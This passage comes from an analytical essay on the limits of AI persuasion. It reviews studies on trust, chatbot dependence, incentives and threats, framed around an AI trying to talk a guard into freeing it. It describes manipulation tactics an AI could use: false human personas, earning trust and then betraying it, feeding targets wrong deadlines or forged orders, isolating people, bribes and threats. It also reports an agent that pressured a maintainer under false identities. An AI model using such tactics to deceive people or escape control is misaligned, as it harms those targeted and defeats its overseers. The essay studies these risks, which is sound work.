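Vigilance also depends on whom people think they are talking to. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change people's minds while presenting itself as either a person or an AI. People argued back less when they thought it was an AI, because they assumed it could not be persuaded. Arguing back makes people think of more reasons for their own view, so those who argued less were easier to persuade. The advantage of presenting itself as an AI shrank when the researchers told participants that it could be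 persuaded, and there was no advantage when the message was one-way. An agent could exploit this tendency, but a small change in what people believe about the agent could weaken the effect.

### False identities and earned trust

An agent that people don't trust can pretend to be someone they would trust. Linch discusses a study in which researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts' personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The accounts ranked in the 98th percentile of the forum's users for changing minds. In an earlier OpenAI test, paid raters had placed arguments by the model behind these accounts at about the 78th percentile.

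Linch considers the study more realistic than most because real manipulators will lie too. But the gap between the two percentiles doesn't show how much the lies helped, because one test counted changed minds and the other used ratings of written arguments. Also, unlike a guard, people who post on that forum have asked to hear the other side. In July 2026, an AI agent under test used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused.

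An agent could instead earn trust honestly and then betray it. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes an assistant that is reliable on everything its user can check, so the user comes to rely on it for things he can't. Vigilance offers little protection, because a vigilant person trusts a source with a good record. If an assistant has given the guard 300 correct answers, he might apply the rule of three and conclude that it is wrong less than 1% of the time, but that reasoning fails if the assistant can choose when to be wrong.

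Even so, the essay sets a modest standard for what it calls highly competent persuasion. After talking to the AI for as long as they like, about half of people must trust it more than other sources for the next few days. An agent could meet that standard and still fail to persuade about half of the people it targets.

### Controlling what a person reads

Someone who relies on one source can also make a mistake without being persuaded of anything controversial. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports tests of seven chatbots for a nonprofit. In October, 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could have misled a voter. Claude, for example, gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Its developer, Anthropic, said some safeguards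 may not have been active in part of the testing, but the nonprofit got comparable results through the ordinary web interface.

These were errors, but an agent could deliberately give a wrong deadline and choose who received it. The voter would have no reason to argue, because people don't expect dates to be propaganda. An agent that controlled all the guard's messages could also forge an order from his supervisor. The guard might then check whether his supervisor is trustworthy without thinking to ask who wrote the message.

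This kind of influence depends on the target not checking other sources. A letter from the election office would expose the false deadline, and a phone call to the supervisor would expose the forged order. It also works better for some outcomes than others. A false date can stop someone from voting but can't make them vote for a candidate they dislike.

### Rivals, friends and second thoughts

An election has at least two competing persuaders, unlike most persuasion trials. If one chatbot moves a person 13 points towards a policy and an equally good one moves them 13 points back, the person ends up where they started. Simon and Altay cite an experiment that removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 American election. It found no effect on how people rated the candidates or whether they voted. The two sides' advertisements may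 have been cancelling out in their effect on ratings, but this explains the turnout result less well, because both parties try to get their supporters to vote.

An agent trying to persuade a guard to open a door faces opposing influence even if nobody campaigns against opening it. The guard's employer has already told him to keep the door shut and pays him to do it. He may also have a colleague to ask, as the nurses did in the hospital experiment where most refused to give the overdose.

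Friends protect people even if not everyone consults them. If an agent could persuade 99% of its targets, but half of those people asked a friend before acting and the friends talked nine in ten of them out of it, the agent's success rate would fall to about 54%. A capable AI adviser could do the same, and might be much harder to fool.

To stop the target from consulting other people, the agent has to isolate him. It could ask him to keep a secret, turn him against his colleagues, or become the friend he consults. Each of these takes time, and asking for secrecy may arouse suspicion. Con artists ask for it anyway, often with an invented deadline that leaves the victim no time to consult anyone.

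The target can also end the conversation or sleep on the decision. European Union law gives shoppers 14 days to cancel most online purchases so that they can reconsider. Second thoughts don't help after an irreversible act, so an agent that needs a door opened only once will press for an immediate answer. An agent that needs lasting cooperation doesn't have to convince the target permanently in one conversation. *Risks from AI persuasion* notes that it only has to come back before the effect wears off.

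### Months of conversation with a chatbot

A long-term companion could weaken several of these obstacles at once because it has the target's attention and trust and may replace the friends who would object. El-Sayed and Brown (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, treat prolonged, two-way interaction as a new kind of persuasion risk. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) raises the possibility that people who treat chatbots as colleagues or partners will come to defer to them, but also that chatbots will add almost nothing to what advertisers and propagandists already do.

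Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day ended the study lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and spent less time with other people. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version of the chatbot but not an amount of use, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

Attachment to an AI model can move people to act. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. But the users were defending something they already valued, and there is no evidence that GPT-4o planned the protest.

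Some users have developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of its weekly users, or about 560,000 of 800 million, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate has no comparison group. Many of those people would have been ill anyway, and some may have turned to the chatbot because of their illness.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used an AI system to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude. About one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and about one in 6,000 had severe potential to distort their actions. These ratings cover potential harm in single conversations, so they don't show how many people's beliefs or actions changed as a result. They could also miss harm that builds up over many conversations that each look mild.

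Such cases show that a chatbot can contribute to profound changes in a person, which is seriously concerning. But they are poor evidence of steering, because nobody chose the person or the delusion in advance. *my brush with superhuman persuasion* treats psychosis as a different kind of problem from persuasion, and notes that writing and radio have triggered it too.

*Risks from AI persuasion* similarly notes that brain damage can make people believe impostors have replaced their family, but that it seems much harder to make someone adopt a belief the agent chooses. The essay suggests that beliefs about whom to trust may be a worrying exception, because they may be close to the kinds of belief that go wrong by themselves. This might help explain cults. An agent that could reliably make someone trust it would not need to instill many other beliefs, but nobody has shown that an agent could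 do this to a chosen person.

### Payment, threats and locked doors

Words influence a target only if he judges them to be true, but he can accept a payment while distrusting everything else the agent says. Simon and Altay note that campaigns urging people to stop smoking achieve little compared with raising the price of cigarettes.

Incentives are not fully reliable either. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) studied Israeli day-care centres that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. Late collections roughly doubled, probably because parents came to see lateness as a service they could buy. Similarly, a guard might do a favour for a friend but be insulted by a bribe or report it.

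The target of a threat often has an urgent reason to give in, but he must believe that the agent will carry the threat out if he refuses and leave him alone if he complies. Coveware, which deals with ransomware gangs for their victims, reported that only 23% of the victims it handled paid in the third quarter of 2025, even though the gangs held something valuable. These victims are organisations with lawyers and backup copies, so a frightened individual might well give in more often.

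Controlling a person's surroundings can be much more reliable, because it leaves them fewer ways to do something unexpected. An agent could lock the guard in, cut off his phone, keep his friends away and decide when he sleeps, as prison interrogators have done. But the reliability would then come from locks and isolation, and the agent would need at least as much of both to control the next person.

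An experimenter could measure the effect of persuasion by making the same offer with and without the persuader. If 60% of guards accept $10,000 when they read the terms on a plain card, and 65% accept when a superintelligence presents the same terms, the agent's success rate is 65%, but its eloquence adds only five percentage points. Eloquence adds nothing if someone outside has already unlocked the door, because the outcome no longer depends on the guard.

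This matters most for an AI confined to a text screen. It may have no money and no control over locks, and people worry that it could talk a guard into giving it both. Evidence that bribes or imprisonment work can't show that the AI would succeed, because those methods require the power it is trying to get. It could promise a reward or threaten later revenge, but the guard would have to believe it, so his vigilance would matter again.
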